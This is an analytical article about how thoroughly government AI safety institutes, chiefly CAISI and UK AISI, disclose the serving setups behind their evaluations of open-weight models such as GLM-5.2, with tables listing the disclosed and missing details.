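CAISI is asking what becomes available to everyone once GLM-5.2's weights are public, and a test behind Z.ai's filters could understate that danger. CAISI points out that even its own results are only a lower limit on the danger, because it tested no copies with the refusals removed. The results also don't show what most users would encounter, since very few people run the model the way CAISI did and most use Z.ai's app or a paid API. Testing a popular host wouldn't make the results typical either, because hosts differ so much from one another.

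CAISI chose FP8 to resemble Z.ai's service, but left out additional safeguards to resemble a model that users run themselves. Many of those users probably also choose FP8, which needs half the memory of the 16-bit release, so the combination is realistic. But the results don't show how the 16-bit release behaves, and the GPQA and AIME checks don't establish whether it refuses the same requests.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off. For the safeguards tests, it switched them on, as they are for the public. GLM-5.2 had no added safeguards in either case. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Like a comparison of unfiltered R1 with o1, this result therefore shows which model is easier to misuse, but not that Z.ai trained its model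 to refuse less than Anthropic trained Opus.

CAISI's records are better for the Chinese models than for the American ones. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, so it couldn't inspect their files, precision or serving software. CAISI could keep its copy of GLM-5.2 fixed, but it might not have noticed if a provider changed one of the API models between tests.

Outsiders can't repeat much of the evaluation because PortBench and the safeguards questions are private. Withholding them is reasonable because it reduces the risk that developers have trained on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the name of the inference engine or the commit.

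### What other evaluators disclose

UK AISI published much less about the models it tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the tests in detail, including 70 short tasks with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its only information about how GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were served is a footnote saying that UK AISI didn't use the developers' own services, which could mean it used its own servers or a commercial host. UK AISI adds that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

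CAISI's publications also vary in detail. Its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refers readers to a September report for the method. That report predates the model's release, so it can't specify which copy CAISI used.

| Evaluation | Where the model ran | Precision | Developer's score reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
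| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cloud H200s and B200s | Not stated | GPQA-Diamond |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cloud servers | FP8 | GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Unnamed host | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Not the developers' services | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps matter most for K2 Thinking, because CAISI also measured censorship. When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. The page alone doesn't establish whether CAISI ran the weights itself or used Moonshot's service. If it ran the weights, the difference comes from Moonshot's training, but if it used the service, a filter or system prompt could have contributed.

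Agreement between evaluators can partly make up for missing details. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on its short tasks, though on simulated networks the model only matched the older Opus 4.5. If one institute's server had been badly faulty, the results would probably have differed more. But neither institute names its inference engine, so both could have used the same one and had the same fault.

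Some independent testers name their hosts, so readers can look up how well those hosts serve the model. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, a blog post comparing how well models find software bugs, used Together AI for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and Cloudflare for Kimi K2.6. Naming the hosts also lets readers see a weakness in the comparison, since any difference between Kimi and the other models could be due to Cloudflare.

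Agent tests need full transcripts as well as a description of the setup. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, says that evaluators who check only an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. Transcripts would show such mistakes, as well as the dropped tool calls and missing reasoning that indicate a serving fault.

### A disclosure record

The table shows a short record for CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. For each field, the last column gives the conclusion a reader couldn't safely draw if a report omitted it.

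| Field | What CAISI discloses | Conclusion blocked if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and commit | GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, no commit | A later download is the model tested |
| Precision | FP8, without saying who made the copy | The result applies to the 16-bit release |
| Host | CAISI's own servers | No outside host altered the replies |
| Inference engine | Not stated | Failed tool calls are the model's fault |
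| Hardware | H200, B200 and B300 | The claimed model could have run on this setup |
| Chat template | Not stated | Odd replies aren't a formatting fault |
| Settings | Z.ai's recommendations, with only the mathematics prompt printed | A different score elsewhere contradicts this one |
| Safeguards | None added to GLM-5.2 | Refusals come from the weights |
| Test dates | Not stated | The test came before or after a known fix |
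| Reproduction check | GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, without Z.ai's scores | The setup had no gross fault |

A reader can partly reconstruct the dates. CAISI can't have downloaded the weights before 16 June, and NIST (2026) released the results on 17 July. The report's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the cover date doesn't reliably show when the work ended.

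The commit would be the most useful addition because it would identify the exact weights and normally the chat template too. The engine's name and version would be the next most useful, since GLM-5.2's cyber and software scores depend on tool calls. If another tester got 35% on ExploitBench instead of 21.4%, nobody could tell from CAISI's report whether that tester had a better agent program or CAISI's engine had lost some of the model's tool calls.
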